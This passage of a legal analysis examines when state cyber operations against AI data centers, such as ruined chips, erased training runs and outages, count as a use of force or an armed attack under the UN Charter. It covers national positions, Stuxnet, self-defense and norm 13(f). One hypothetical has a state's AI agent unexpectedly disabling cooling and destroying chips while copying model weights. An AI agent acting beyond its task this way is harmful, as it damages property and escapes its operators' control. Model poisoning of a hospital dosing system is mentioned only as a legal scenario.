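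The Tallinn experts took the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment, which used it to identify armed attacks. They reasoned that every armed attack is also a use of force, so the same test could apply to both. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) surveyed national positions on the law governing resort to force. They found that no state had objected to the approach and that a growing number had adopted it. The African Union and NATO's military doctrine also endorse it.

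The comparison works well when an operation breaks something. It helps less when nothing breaks, because conventional weapons nearly always cause physical damage.

The Nicaragua judgment shows that a state can use force indirectly. The court found that the United States had used force by arming and training rebels, without needing to attribute the rebels' own attacks to it. By analogy, if State A trained and equipped hackers who ruined the chips, State A may have used force even if the hackers' operation was not legally attributable to it. France goes further and says that merely financing people to carry out cyberattacks against it could be a use of force. That is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that funding the rebels was not a use of force.

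### The eight factors in the worked case

The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors that states are likely to consider when deciding whether a cyber operation that causes no physical harm is a use of force. The factors, which are not exhaustive, are severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability, military character, state involvement and presumptive legality.

Severity is the only factor that can determine by itself whether an operation is a use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), physical harm to people or property is enough, while minor inconvenience is not. The destruction variant ruins 20,000 chips, so State B may need no other factor. The outage and the erasure do no physical harm, so their severity depends on how much they affect critical national interests. One company's lost chip time is weak evidence of such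 an effect.

Immediacy is how soon the harm appears. It matters because a slow harm gives states time to settle a dispute peacefully. State B can show immediate harm in all three variants, whether the site stops, the files disappear, or the chips overheat. Directness is the number of steps between the operation and the harm. Deleting files is as direct as an operation can be. Ruining chips by disabling the cooling adds one step, but the connection is still close.

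Invasiveness depends largely on how secure the system was. State A could cause the outage by flooding the site with traffic from outside, which is hardly invasive. It would have to get deep into a protected network to erase the training and every checkpoint. This factor carries little weight alone, since espionage can be just as invasive and is not a use of force.

Measurability favors State B in all three variants because State B can quantify each loss. Its figures for the outage and the erasure are less certain because they depend on chip rental prices.

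Military character would be strong in any variant if State A's military cyber command carried out the operation or the site was used to build models for State B's armed forces. It would be weaker if a civilian intelligence agency attacked a purely commercial site. State involvement is high in every variant because State A conducts the operation itself, but it would be lower if State A had only helped a contractor.

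Presumptive legality reflects the principle that states may do what international law does not forbid. Propaganda, espionage and economic pressure are presumptively lawful, so other states are less likely to call them force. A state that applies economic pressure usually withholds its own trade and does not disable machines in another country, so State A's argument would be weak if it presented the outage or the erasure as economic pressure.

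Destruction therefore qualifies on severity if the damage is large enough. Several other factors support treating the outage and the erasure as force, but they would also support treating many state-run intrusions that nobody considers force in the same way. The factors do not show how much non-physical harm is enough. The Netherlands says they are not "binding legal criteria", and Schmitt and Pakkam caution that states apply them selectively and add their own. The African Union adds duration, which would help State B distinguish a 10-day outage from one that lasts an hour.

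### What states say about harm without physical damage

Under several governments' positions, State B could rely only on physical harm to show a use of force. The United States said in 2021 that operations causing "death, injury, or significant destruction" would likely be a use of force, and it compares their physical consequences with those of a bomb or missile. Israel's 2020 position covers an operation "expected to cause physical damage, injury, or death", although it leaves room to examine other cases as practice develops. Britain's 2021 test is whether the conduct has "the same or similar effects" as kinetic means, but Britain did not say whether a loss of functionality could qualify. Iran's armed forces referred in 2020 to "material damage to property and/or persons" that is widespread and grave.

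Italy takes an intermediate position. In 2021, it linked force to physical damage, injury or death and described the inclusion of operations that cause only a loss of functionality as "controversial". But it added that including them could be justified, because states can now interrupt essential services without causing physical damage.

Other governments leave more room:

- France (2019) "does not rule out the possibility" that an operation without physical effects is force. It would consider the origin of the operation, whether the instigator was military, the extent of the intrusion, the effects and the target.
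- The Netherlands (2019) says the same of an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact".
- Norway (2021) includes "severe disruption to the functioning of the State", for example through sabotage of a public or private power grid. It also says that attacks on banks may qualify if they cause "widespread economic effects and destabilisation".
- Ireland (2023) includes "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure".
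- Denmark (2023) would consider the malfunction of a state's financial system if it led to "significant economic damage".

Australia and Poland are harder to classify. Australia's 2020 position includes damage to the victim state's "functioning" as well as to objects. In 2022, Poland gave "a missile defence system deactivation" as one of its examples of possible force, which need not break anything but could leave a country open to attack.

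Both sides appeal to the Charter's object and purpose. Ireland argues that Article 2(4) should cover modern operations that lack a physical element. Finland says that the purpose is to prevent armed activities from escalating, and that how to treat a financial collapse needs further thought. The National argues in an opinion article that financial damage is never force, however large, and that a narrow reading best protects weaker states against strong ones. Ireland's argument is stronger when lost services endanger people. For purely financial losses, Finland's caution is more persuasive, because a lower threshold would give governments more chances to present a military response as lawful.

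States have gone further in these positions than in their conduct. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, as of 2022 no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force. The EU told the UN in 2026 that its members would continue to extend and update their understanding of the law, so an adviser should check for newer versions of these positions before quoting them.

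### The sentence removed from the UN report

In July 2025 the UN working group on cyber security came close to adopting the Tallinn test. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* quotes the first draft of the final report, which stated that a cyber operation "may constitute a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable" to those of other operations that reach that level. The EU, Britain, Australia, South Korea and others supported the sentence, but negotiators removed it at the request of Russia, Cuba, Iran and others. Gronke and Steinbrecher also list Israel among the states that resisted such language.

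Supporters tried to restore the sentence, arguing that it recorded concrete progress already found in national and regional positions, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Late in the session, Switzerland read it aloud and asked for its return, as the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The OEWG on ICTs 2021-2025 will convene for its eleventh (and last)* shows. The final report still omitted it.

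The states that opposed the sentence did not necessarily oppose the test. In positions published in 2020, Israel and Iran had both judged cyber operations by their physical consequences. Gronke and Steinbrecher attribute the resistance to differing views on the threshold. Russia objects more broadly, denying that existing law applies automatically to computer networks. But Russia (2024) acknowledged a common understanding that the principle of non-use of force applies. State B could therefore cite Russia as accepting the ban, but not as agreeing to any particular threshold.

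Even if the sentence had survived, it would not have decided the erasure variant, because it did not address whether effects without physical damage can be comparable to those of conventional force. That question is still open at the UN. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Switzerland spoke for 33 states that want the new forum to discuss the ban on force and self-defense together as one of five legal topics.

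### Whether $288 million of lost training is enough

The erasure is not a use of force under the positions that rely on physical harm, because the drives and chips still work. It would probably not be one under most of the more open positions either. The Netherlands requires a very serious impact, Norway looks for widespread effects and destabilization, and Denmark's example concerns a state's financial system. A $288 million loss is unlikely to destabilize a national economy, even if late-2026 rental prices nearly double it.

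State B could object that this makes the law depend arbitrarily on the technology used to destroy the files. If State A had bombed the drives that held them, it would have used force, and the court has said the choice of weapon does not matter. The reply is that bombing counts as force because it wrecks property and endangers people nearby, not because the files were expensive. To treat erasure as force solely because of its cost, states would have to extend the rule to economic harm.

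A model's purpose may matter more than its training cost. France says that penetrating military systems to compromise its defense capabilities could be a use of force even without physical damage. If State A's cyber command erased a model that State B's air defenses depended on, State B could make a serious argument under the French approach that this was a use of force. Ireland's wording might also support that argument if the erased model ran critical infrastructure. Neither text offers much support if the model was an unfinished commercial chatbot.

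### Stuxnet

The nearest precedent for the destruction variant is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the industrial controllers of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed, putting them under damaging strain, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. There were no publicly reported injuries. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

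The first Tallinn Manual reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, because it physically damaged equipment, but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, which is a higher category. The National classifies it as an armed attack.

States have said much less. Iran's president conceded in 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, and Iranian officials later blamed the United States and Israel. But Brazil observed in 2021 that it was generally understood that no state had ever claimed a cyberattack violated the ban on force. Iran may have wanted to play down the damage, and it would have had to prove who was responsible. Other governments may have been reluctant to defend a nuclear program that the Security Council had told Iran to suspend.

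Because of this silence, State B cannot cite Stuxnet as a case in which governments applied the rule to damage by cyber means. State A cannot cite it as a precedent for lawful sabotage either, since no government has openly claimed a right to carry out such an operation. Iran's 2020 statement on material damage shows that it regards some destructive cyber operations as force, but Iran requires the harm to be widespread and grave, which might exclude the loss of centrifuges in a single plant.

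### Whether the ruined chips are "significant" destruction

The American position does not define "significant", and Finland considers a precise quantitative threshold impossible. Still, the loss of 20,000 chips should qualify. They are a fifth of the site's chips and cost $600 million to replace. If a small missile had hit one hall at night and ruined the same equipment without hurting anyone, few governments would hesitate to call it force. The Tallinn experts' view of Stuxnet also supports this conclusion, since Stuxnet ruined far fewer machines.

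The data center's private ownership should not matter, though State A could cite it to distinguish the operation from Stuxnet, which targeted a government nuclear plant at Natanz. Iran's position covers vital infrastructure whoever owns it, and Norway's examples include private power grids. A commercial data center might not qualify as vital infrastructure, but the American and Israeli tests for physical damage do not require it to.

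The company's ability to buy new chips is also no defense. According to France, a use of force may fall short of an armed attack because its effects are limited or reversible, which implies that an operation with such effects can still be a use of force.

State A would have a better argument that it did not use force if its AI agent had damaged the cooling by accident while copying model weights. State A would still be responsible for the damage, but some states would also consider what it expected to happen. Australia looks at the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences, and the United States lists intent among its factors. State B would need to show that State A knew, or should have expected, that the agent could overheat the chips. Messages about the cooling system would be useful evidence.

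A much smaller loss might not qualify as a use of force. Twenty ruined chips would cost $600,000, and many governments would probably treat that as a breach of sovereignty at most. State B also has to prove that the chips are permanently ruined. If they shut down automatically before overheating and work again after a restart, the operation caused only an outage, even if it nearly destroyed them.

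### Blackouts and hospitals

The 10-day outage is unlikely to be a use of force if its only result is lost chip time. CCDCOE doubts that the blackout in its scenario, which hurts nobody and causes no physical damage, is a use of force under current law. Norway might consider a blackout that severely disrupted the state to be one, but an idle commercial data center would not ordinarily cause that much disruption.

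The answer changes if the operation spreads to the local grid and people die. CCDCOE mentions patients who go without timely treatment because a hospital has lost power. The National argues that deaths from a winter blackout are indistinguishable from deaths caused by a missile. It also ranks the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply among the gravest operations. That ranking goes further than CCDCOE's analysis and is harder to justify if the only proven effect was a temporary loss of power.

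State B must connect the deaths to the operation. Under the American test, the activity must have "proximately" resulted in death, so State B must show more than that a patient died during the outage. Suppose State A cuts power to the data center by disabling a substation that also supplies a hospital, the backup generators fail, and patients on ventilators die. If State A knew that the substation served the hospital, State B has a strong case even if State A blames the generators, because State A knew it was cutting off power to people who needed it to live.

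The connection is weaker if the hospital only kept its records in the data center, because staff might be able to use paper records or send patients elsewhere. State B would need medical evidence that the outage delayed a particular treatment and that the delay was fatal. Australia's test would also count this indirect harm if State A could reasonably have expected it, for example because the company publicly named the hospital as a customer.

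A few deaths could be enough to make an operation a use of force if State A intended or clearly foresaw them. In 2018 Britain called the poisoning of a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury an unlawful use of force, although it had harmed only a handful of people. The comparison is imperfect because that was a chemical attack on individuals.

By the same reasoning, corrupting a model can be a use of force. Poisoning a commercial model probably does not qualify if the only result is that the company has to withdraw it. If State A poisons a model that a hospital uses to set drug doses, and patients die as a result, the operation is a use of force even under the narrower positions. State B would then have to prove that the altered data caused the wrong doses and that State A expected, or should have expected, someone to rely on them.

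## Test for an armed attack and a right of self-defense

Ruining 20,000 chips was probably a use of force, but State B may use force in response only if the operation was also an armed attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security. No treaty defines an armed attack, as O’Meara (2025) points out in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*.

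The Tallinn Manual has five rules on self-defense. Rule 71 sets the threshold for an armed attack, Rule 72 requires necessity and proportionality, Rule 73 concerns timing, Rule 74 allows other states to help, and Rule 75 requires a report to the Security Council.

### Only the gravest uses of force

The usual threshold comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The court treated only "the most grave forms of the use of force" as armed attacks, judging them by their scale and effects. Sending armed bands across a border could qualify if it was as serious as an attack by regular troops, but supplying rebels with weapons did not.

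Most of the governments quoted in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions, follow the court, and their examples usually involve deaths. New Zealand's example is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and loss of life. Denmark's is an operation that disables air traffic control, causing planes to crash. Ireland expects a cyber operation to reach the threshold only in exceptional circumstances. France observed in 2019 that no state had yet described a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

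Some governments would also count grave harm without deaths or physical damage as an armed attack. Singapore's example is a long outage of its critical infrastructure, and Italy includes disruption of critical infrastructure. France includes "considerable physical or economic damage", but its example is a failure that could paralyze "whole swathes of the country's activity". Neither the $48 million outage nor the $288 million erasure, at one commercial site, comes close to that scale. The Netherlands notes that states have not reached a consensus on whether operations with very serious but non-physical consequences qualify.

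### What the American view changes

The United States does not use a separate gravity threshold. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defense "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". CCDCOE calls this an outlier position, and no other government has publicly adopted it for cyber operations.

Supporters of the American view argue that an attacker could otherwise keep using force just below the threshold without risking a forcible response. Critics mainly object that it risks escalation, especially when a victim may have misidentified the attacker. Koh answered that any response must still be necessary and proportionate.

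On the American view, the destruction variant is an armed attack. State A could object that Koh also spoke of "a use of deadly force", and nobody died when the chips were destroyed. But the 2021 American statement on significant destruction covers armed attacks as well as uses of force.

Under the majority view, the result is uncertain. Poland's test of damage to "property of significant value" and Denmark's test of "significant physical damage" both favor State B. Switzerland requires "extensive material damage", which is harder to show at a single site. State A would cite the French exception for limited or reversible effects, since the company can buy new chips. No government specifies a monetary threshold. Germany considers classifying a cyber operation as an armed attack to be a political decision within the framework of international law.

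State B can again compare the operation to a missile strike on the same building. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be enough to trigger the right of self-defense. But a company's data center, unlike a warship, is not normally part of a state's armed forces. The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack. State B can reasonably claim that the operation was one, but many governments would probably reject that claim.

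China could also cite American doctrine to justify a military response if the United States sabotaged a Chinese data center and ruined its chips.

### Adding smaller operations together

Suppose that State A ruins 2,000 chips at each of ten data centers in State B over three months. At $30,000 per chip, each operation destroys $60 million of equipment, and together they destroy $600 million. If State B may count the operations together, it has the same claim of self-defense as in the destruction variant, but otherwise it has ten much weaker claims.

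France would add together the effects of separate attacks if they are coordinated and come from the same entity, or from several acting in concert. Singapore says much the same, and the Tallinn experts agreed, provided the victim has convincing evidence that the incidents are related. O'Meara finds general support for this rule among scholars and in some recent state practice, but does not consider it clearly established. State B must therefore prove who carried out each operation that it counts. If it can link only six of the ten to State A, it can count only $360 million. Neither France nor Singapore says whether a state may also count operations against data centers in other countries.

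Counting operations together increases the total harm but does not change its kind. Ten outages like the one in the worked case would cost $480 million without causing physical damage. They might count as an armed attack under the French or Singaporean position if the ten sites together ran services on which the country depended, but probably not if the sites only trained commercial models.

NATO has gradually adopted similar language. According to Defense One's *When Does a 'Cyber Attack' Demand Retaliation?* (2021), most analysts had assumed since the alliance's 2014 summit that a cyberattack would have to be as destructive as a physical one to count as an armed attack. In 2021 the allies said that cumulative activity might also qualify. NATO's *Vilnius Summit Communiqué* (2023) repeated that a "single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the level of an armed attack,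 and left that to be decided case by case. Global Times reported that China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing NATO of double standards.

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, from July 2026, reaffirms collective defense but does not repeat the wording on cumulative activity. That omission is weak evidence of a policy change, because the allies left out much else. Dublin City University's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara* notes that the declaration has six clauses, compared with nearly forty in 2024.

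### What a defensive reply may do

Even after an armed attack, State B may use force only if nothing milder would stop the attack. O'Meara lists alternatives such as diplomacy, countermeasures, law enforcement and fixing the vulnerability the intruder used. The United States likewise says a state should first consider whether defenses short of force would be enough. If State B's engineers can permanently lock State A out of the data center, State B does not need to destroy anything in State A.

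Necessity also limits the choice of target. O'Meara argues that a state must direct defensive force at the attacker and only at military targets connected with the attack. State B could therefore aim at the servers of the military unit that ruined the chips, but not at a commercial AI data center in State A merely because State A had attacked one. Using a self-replicating program that might spread to other countries would be unlawful for the same reason. State B also needs good evidence of who attacked. The Netherlands rules out any form of self-defense without "adequate proof of the origin or source of the attack".

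Proportionality limits force to what is needed to end the attack. It does not require the two sides' losses to match. If State B loses $600 million of chips, that does not entitle it to destroy $600 million of State A's property. If disabling a few servers would end the operation, State B must stop there. If those servers are part of a large military network that keeps the attack going, State B may have to do more damage than it suffered. It must also take account of harm to civilians and other states. O'Meara advises a limited initial response because the victim may not yet know the full scale of the attack.

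Timing is likely to be State B's greatest difficulty. A cyber operation may end before anyone discovers it, and force used only to punish State A would be an unlawful reprisal. State B must therefore show that the attack is continuing or that another is coming. Many governments would allow force against an imminent attack. Evidence that State A still has access to the remaining 80,000 chips would help, although access alone does not prove that it intends to damage them. State B must act within a reasonable time, but the weeks it spends identifying the attacker should not count against it, since it may not use force until it has done so.

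State B must report its action to the Security Council immediately. Brazil quotes the International Court of Justice's view that failing to report may suggest that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defense. The report should identify the armed attack and explain why force was necessary. France says that a state must suspend its response once the Council takes charge of the matter. If State A is a permanent member, it can veto Council action against itself. If it does, State B's right of self-defense continues as long as force remains necessary.

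### When conventional weapons are allowed

State B may answer a cyber armed attack with conventional weapons. Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Poland and the United States all say so. Poland reasons that a victim limited to cyber operations might have no effective defense against an attacker that hardly depends on computers, and that the victim may also lack the skill to carry out a cyber operation of its own.

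A missile strike would have to meet the same conditions as a cyber response. For example, the unit that attacked the data center may be preparing another attack from a military building in State A. If State B can reliably disable the unit's servers over the network, bombing the building is unnecessary. If the servers are cut off from outside networks and no other measure would stop the attack in time, a strike on the building could be lawful. State B would have to consider the people inside and nearby, and the risk of starting a war would also make the strike harder to justify. The Netherlands says proportionality rules out measures that risk escalation and are not strictly necessary.

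### Help from other states and NATO's Article 5

Other states may use force to defend State B, which lawyers call collective self-defense. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required the victim to declare that it had suffered an armed attack and to ask for help. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbors of Nicaragua, and the court rejected that justification. An ally therefore cannot decide for State B that the loss of its chips was an armed attack. The ally's response must also be necessary and proportionate, so having more allies does not increase the amount of force that State B's defense permits.

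Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all (NATO, *Collective defence and Article 5*, 2025). The article does not lower the legal threshold for an armed attack. Malek and Nelwan (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, stress that it is based on Article 51 of the UN Charter and that the allies must report their actions to the Security Council. It also does not commit every ally to fight, because each takes "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean sending engineers and spare chips.

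The treaty also covers only an armed attack "in Europe or North America", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. An attack on a data center in Texas could qualify, but an attack on an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates would not. The Emirates could still ask the United States for help under Article 51, which has no geographical limit.

The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Forces News' *What happens if NATO triggers Article 5*. Malek and Nelwan report that when Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack in 2022, NATO condemned the attack as a serious threat to a member's security but did not invoke the article. In July 2025, NATO responded to Russian cyber activity by promising to use the full range of its capabilities against "the full spectrum of cyber threats" (NATO, 2025). That promise covers minor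 incidents as well as grave ones, so it does not show where the allies would place the threshold for an armed attack.

### Whether State C may defend its company's site

If State A destroys a data center in State B that belongs to a company from State C, State C probably has no right of its own to use force in response. The closest comparison is *Oil Platforms*, in which the United States complained of an attack on the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*. The court answered that, whoever owned the ship, it did not fly the American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. A data center in State B is at least as clearly outside State C as that ship was outside the United States. Finland similarly looks for effects in the target state's territory or in areas under its jurisdiction.

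State C can join in State B's defense only if State B asks, so it may not use force on State B's behalf if State B prefers to settle the matter quietly. State C could still seek compensation for the company's financial loss through diplomatic protection.

The answer might change if the damage reached State C. If hospitals there depended on models running at the site, and patients died when the site failed, State C could argue that it had also suffered an armed attack. It would have to prove causation and foreseeability, as State B would. State C would also have a better claim if its armed forces were operating the site. The fact that the company was developing technology important to State C's economy would not be enough.

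### Force on State D's territory

State B might want to destroy computers in State D that State A is using for the attack. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would allow State B to use force in State D without its consent if State D will not or cannot stop the attack. Supporters of the doctrine have developed it mainly for attacks by private groups. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds versions of it in the justifications that South Africa gave for acting in Zambia in 1980, Israel in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey in Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on it when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

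The United States applies the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to cyber operations. It told UN experts in 2014 that the victim must first make a reasonable effort to obtain the consent of the state where the attackers operate. Most of the Tallinn experts also supported the doctrine. France and Brazil reject it. France says that a state's failure to stop private attackers does not create an exception to the ban on force, and Brazil says the victim may seek only peaceful remedies. Both also reject the premise that a private group acting without a state's involvement can commit an armed attack, although France leaves room for the law to change. Germany, Denmark and Poland accept that premise, but this does not commit them to the doctrine. O'Meara concludes that too little state practice supports the doctrine for it to be established law.

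Terranova would drop the word "unable". Poor countries are the least able to stop private groups that use AI weapons, so the current doctrine would expose them to foreign force most often. This is a serious objection, but without the word, a victim could not use force to stop an ongoing attack from a country that wanted to help and could not. Requiring the victim to offer technical help first would address part of the problem. If State B's engineers could guide State D's hosting company through the shutdown, State D would no longer be unable to act.

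The worked case is unusual because the attacker is another state. State B's right of self-defense against State A therefore does not depend on whether private groups can commit armed attacks, but it does not automatically permit force in State D. If State D suspends State A's accounts, force is unnecessary on every view. If State D refuses, State B could use the American position to argue for destroying the computers, but France and Brazil would probably regard their destruction as an unlawful use of force against State D. Switching the computers off remotely without damaging them would probably not be a use of force, although it could breach State D's sovereignty.

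### The chips alone, and the chips with a deadly blackout

In the destruction variant, State A's cyber command disables the cooling and ruins 20,000 chips, and nobody is hurt. Suppose instead that it stops the cooling by disabling a substation that it knows supplies the region. The same chips are lost, but 300,000 homes also lose power for four winter days and 30 people die.

The deaths remove most of the doubt about the threshold, and State B could call this an armed attack under nearly every published position. Britain compares a cyber operation that makes civilian aircraft crash to bombing an air traffic control tower, and Germany expressly counts deaths that an attack causes indirectly. State A could dispute individual deaths, for example by blaming a hospital's faulty generator, but it would struggle to explain all 30 that way.

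The table shows when State B could use force, assuming that it has proved State A's responsibility.

| Situation | Most states | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ruined, no casualties, no sign of further attacks | Armed attack disputed; no force, because there is nothing left to stop | Armed attack; no force, for the same reason |
| Chips ruined, no casualties, State A about to ruin the rest | Force only if the damage and threat are grave enough, which is disputed | Force allowed if nothing milder would work |
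| Blackout with deaths, power restored, no sign of further attacks | Armed attack; no force | Armed attack; no force |
| Blackout with deaths, State A about to cut the power again | Force allowed if nothing milder would work | Force allowed if nothing milder would work |

The choice between the American and majority views therefore matters most when State A is about to ruin more chips. On the American view, State B could wreck the servers the cyber command is using to prepare the next operation. On the majority view, doing so might itself be an unlawful use of force, because State B would be using force in response to something less than an armed attack.

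If State A is about to cause another deadly blackout, State B could use a destructive cyber operation against those servers, or a conventional strike on the command's building if a cyber operation would not work in time. State B could not black out a region of State A in revenge. If the grid operator could protect the substation by disconnecting it from outside networks, State B would have to rely on that instead of using force.

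## Check the UN norm on critical infrastructure

Where states disagree about whether an operation breaks international law, State B can add a political argument to its legal ones. UN members have agreed since 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities and systems that a society's vital functions depend on.

The wording comes from norm 13(f) in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Experts from 20 states, including Britain, China, Israel, Russia and the United States, adopted the report by consensus, and the General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* credits the United States with getting its preferred norms on critical infrastructure into the text. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese data center, China could cite a norm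 that the United States had promoted.

### The wording of norm 13(f)

Norm 13(f) asks states not to carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use "to provide services to the public". The norm describes this activity as contrary to the state's obligations under international law.

The norm's most important limit is its reference to existing obligations. Read literally, the norm covers an operation only if it already breaks another rule, so State B must first show a breach of sovereignty, an intervention or a use of force. On the British view, a 10-day outage that coerces nobody is none of these, so the norm doesn't cover it. The African Union's view is that the break-in itself is the breach State B needs to show.

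Governments sometimes drop this condition when they restate the norm, and the experts left it out of their own summary. In July 2026 an American delegate told UN members that states should not conduct or knowingly support "malicious cyber activity targeting critical infrastructure", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. State B can quote such statements to show what governments expect of one another, but State A can reply by quoting the norm's full text.

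The word "intentionally" also helps State A in some cases. If its AI agent unexpectedly disabled the cooling while copying model weights, State A can argue that it did not intentionally damage the chips. It is unclear whether "intentionally" applies only to damage or also to impairment.

The phrase "to provide services to the public" is ambiguous too. It most naturally applies only to impairment, so the norm would cover deliberate damage to critical infrastructure even if no public service stops. State A could answer that "otherwise impairs" makes damage just one way of impairing a public service. The difference matters for a data center that only trains models, because damaging it might not interrupt any public service.

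### What a voluntary norm can and cannot do

Disregarding a voluntary norm is not an internationally wrongful act, so it gives State B no right to reparation or countermeasures. State B can have those rights only if State A also broke a binding rule.

The 2015 experts wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit conduct that international law otherwise allows. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) adds that norms do not replace or alter legal obligations. State B therefore cannot make a lawful operation unlawful by citing norm 13(f). State A also cannot defend an unlawful operation by arguing that the data center was not critical infrastructure.

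The norm is most useful for public condemnation, because governments can invoke it together without settling their legal disagreements. In July 2026 Germany joined the European Union and NATO's governing council in condemning Russian cyber operations against government bodies and critical infrastructure. Germany told the UN that some of the operations could have caused catastrophic damage to power grids or hydroelectric dams, and that they contravened the framework for responsible state behavior, which includes the norms. It did not have to name which binding rule each operation broke. Russia called the accusations fabricated and complained that nobody had supplied evidence.

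### Whether a separate legal ban already exists

A norm can also contribute to customary law. Some lawyers therefore ask whether international law already prohibits operations against critical infrastructure as such, whatever other rules they break. CCDCOE gives three reasons for doubting this in its analysis of the blackout scenario:

- Such operations are frequent, and states in a position to react have mostly not condemned them specifically. Frequency alone does not make the operations lawful, but the silence suggests that no ban has formed.
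- The experts' task in 2015 included proposing voluntary norms. Nobody had asked them to identify customary law, and they called their text a set of recommendations.
- The experts wrote "should" instead of "must", and limited the norm to conduct that already violates an international obligation.

The first reason is weaker than it was. SIPRI's *Cyber and digital technologies* notes that more states began publicly naming alleged perpetrators in 2025, and the condemnation of Russia in July 2026 was specific. A supporter of a separate ban could add that UN members have repeatedly reaffirmed the norm since 2015, and that China said in July 2026 that an unnamed country had broken a "taboo on cyber warfare".

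But these statements do not show that the governments believe a separate legal ban exists. Germany cited a framework that mixes law with voluntary norms. Poland condemned the same Russian activity and referred to violations of international law, but named no rule specific to critical infrastructure. CCDCOE's third reason also remains hard to answer, because a text that presupposes a breach of some other rule is poor evidence of a new prohibition. State B should therefore base its legal claim on sovereignty, intervention or force. It can still mention that the site is critical infrastructure, because some governments consider this when deciding whether an operation is a use of force.

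### Protecting the site and asking for help

Under norm 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure from cyber threats. A later group of UN experts explained in a 2021 report that each state chooses its own technical and legal measures for doing so, including ways to restore a system. State B could require AI companies to keep a weekly checkpoint offline. In the erasure variant, the company would then lose at most seven days of training, worth 7 × $4.8 million = $33.6 million, instead of $288 million. A failure by State B to take such measures would not excuse State A.

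The 2021 experts also considered infrastructure that serves several countries, as a data center in the Gulf may. They suggested that the host state encourage cross-border cooperation with the owners and operators to improve the infrastructure's security.

Under norm 13(h), a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack may ask any other state for assistance, and may ask the state whose territory the activity comes from to curb it. In the worked case, State B could ask State C for engineers and State D to suspend the rented computers.

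This norm is broader than 13(f) in that it refers to "malicious" acts and does not require them to be unlawful or to cause damage. After the theft, State B could ask State D to freeze copied weights on the rented computers without first persuading it that the copying broke international law. A refusal would not in itself breach international law, but State D would have to explain it to governments that had endorsed the norm.

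The 2021 experts expected a state that is asked for help to offer whatever it can reasonably provide, without guaranteeing a result. They suggested standard forms in which that state acknowledges the request and, if it can help, indicates when, how and on what terms. State B can find the right official through a UN directory of national contacts that opened in May 2024, though not every member had named a contact by July 2025.

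State B's request will be stronger if it has already decided which facilities are critical. *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (2021), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that states define their critical infrastructure clearly and identify the sectors that qualify. If State B has never classified a training site as critical, State D has an easy reason to decline a request about it.

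### How governments classify data centers

Each state decides which infrastructure on its territory is critical. The 2021 experts' examples include energy, water, health care, education, financial services, telecommunications and elections. Data centers are not among them, but the experts stressed that states may designate other infrastructure. The experts also stressed that they were not condoning attacks on anything they left out.

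Britain has classified data centers as critical most clearly. In September 2024 its government designated them critical national infrastructure, alongside sectors such as energy and water. But Britain does not treat every facility in a critical sector as critical, so the operator of a particular AI site would still need to ask about its status.

The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, places data center service providers in a sector of high criticality. But its preamble excludes in-house data centers that a company runs only for its own purposes. In an EU country, the site in the worked case would probably fall outside this category if the company used it only to train its own models, and inside it if the company rented computing to others. The directive regulates operators and does not define norm 13(f), so a member state could still designate the site under national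 law.

The United States retained its list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors in an April 2024 presidential memorandum. The list includes information technology but has no separate sector for data centers. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A large cloud site could meet that test more easily than a company's training cluster, unless the government regarded the models trained on the cluster as vital to national security.

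China's 2021 regulations likewise define critical information infrastructure by consequences. They cover important networks and systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy, finance, government services and defense technology, if damage, loss of function or a data leak could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. Because the definition includes data leaks, the theft of model weights could matter as much as an outage. When Chinese authorities designate infrastructure as critical, they notify the operator and the public security ministry, so a foreign government may not know whether a given data center has been designated.

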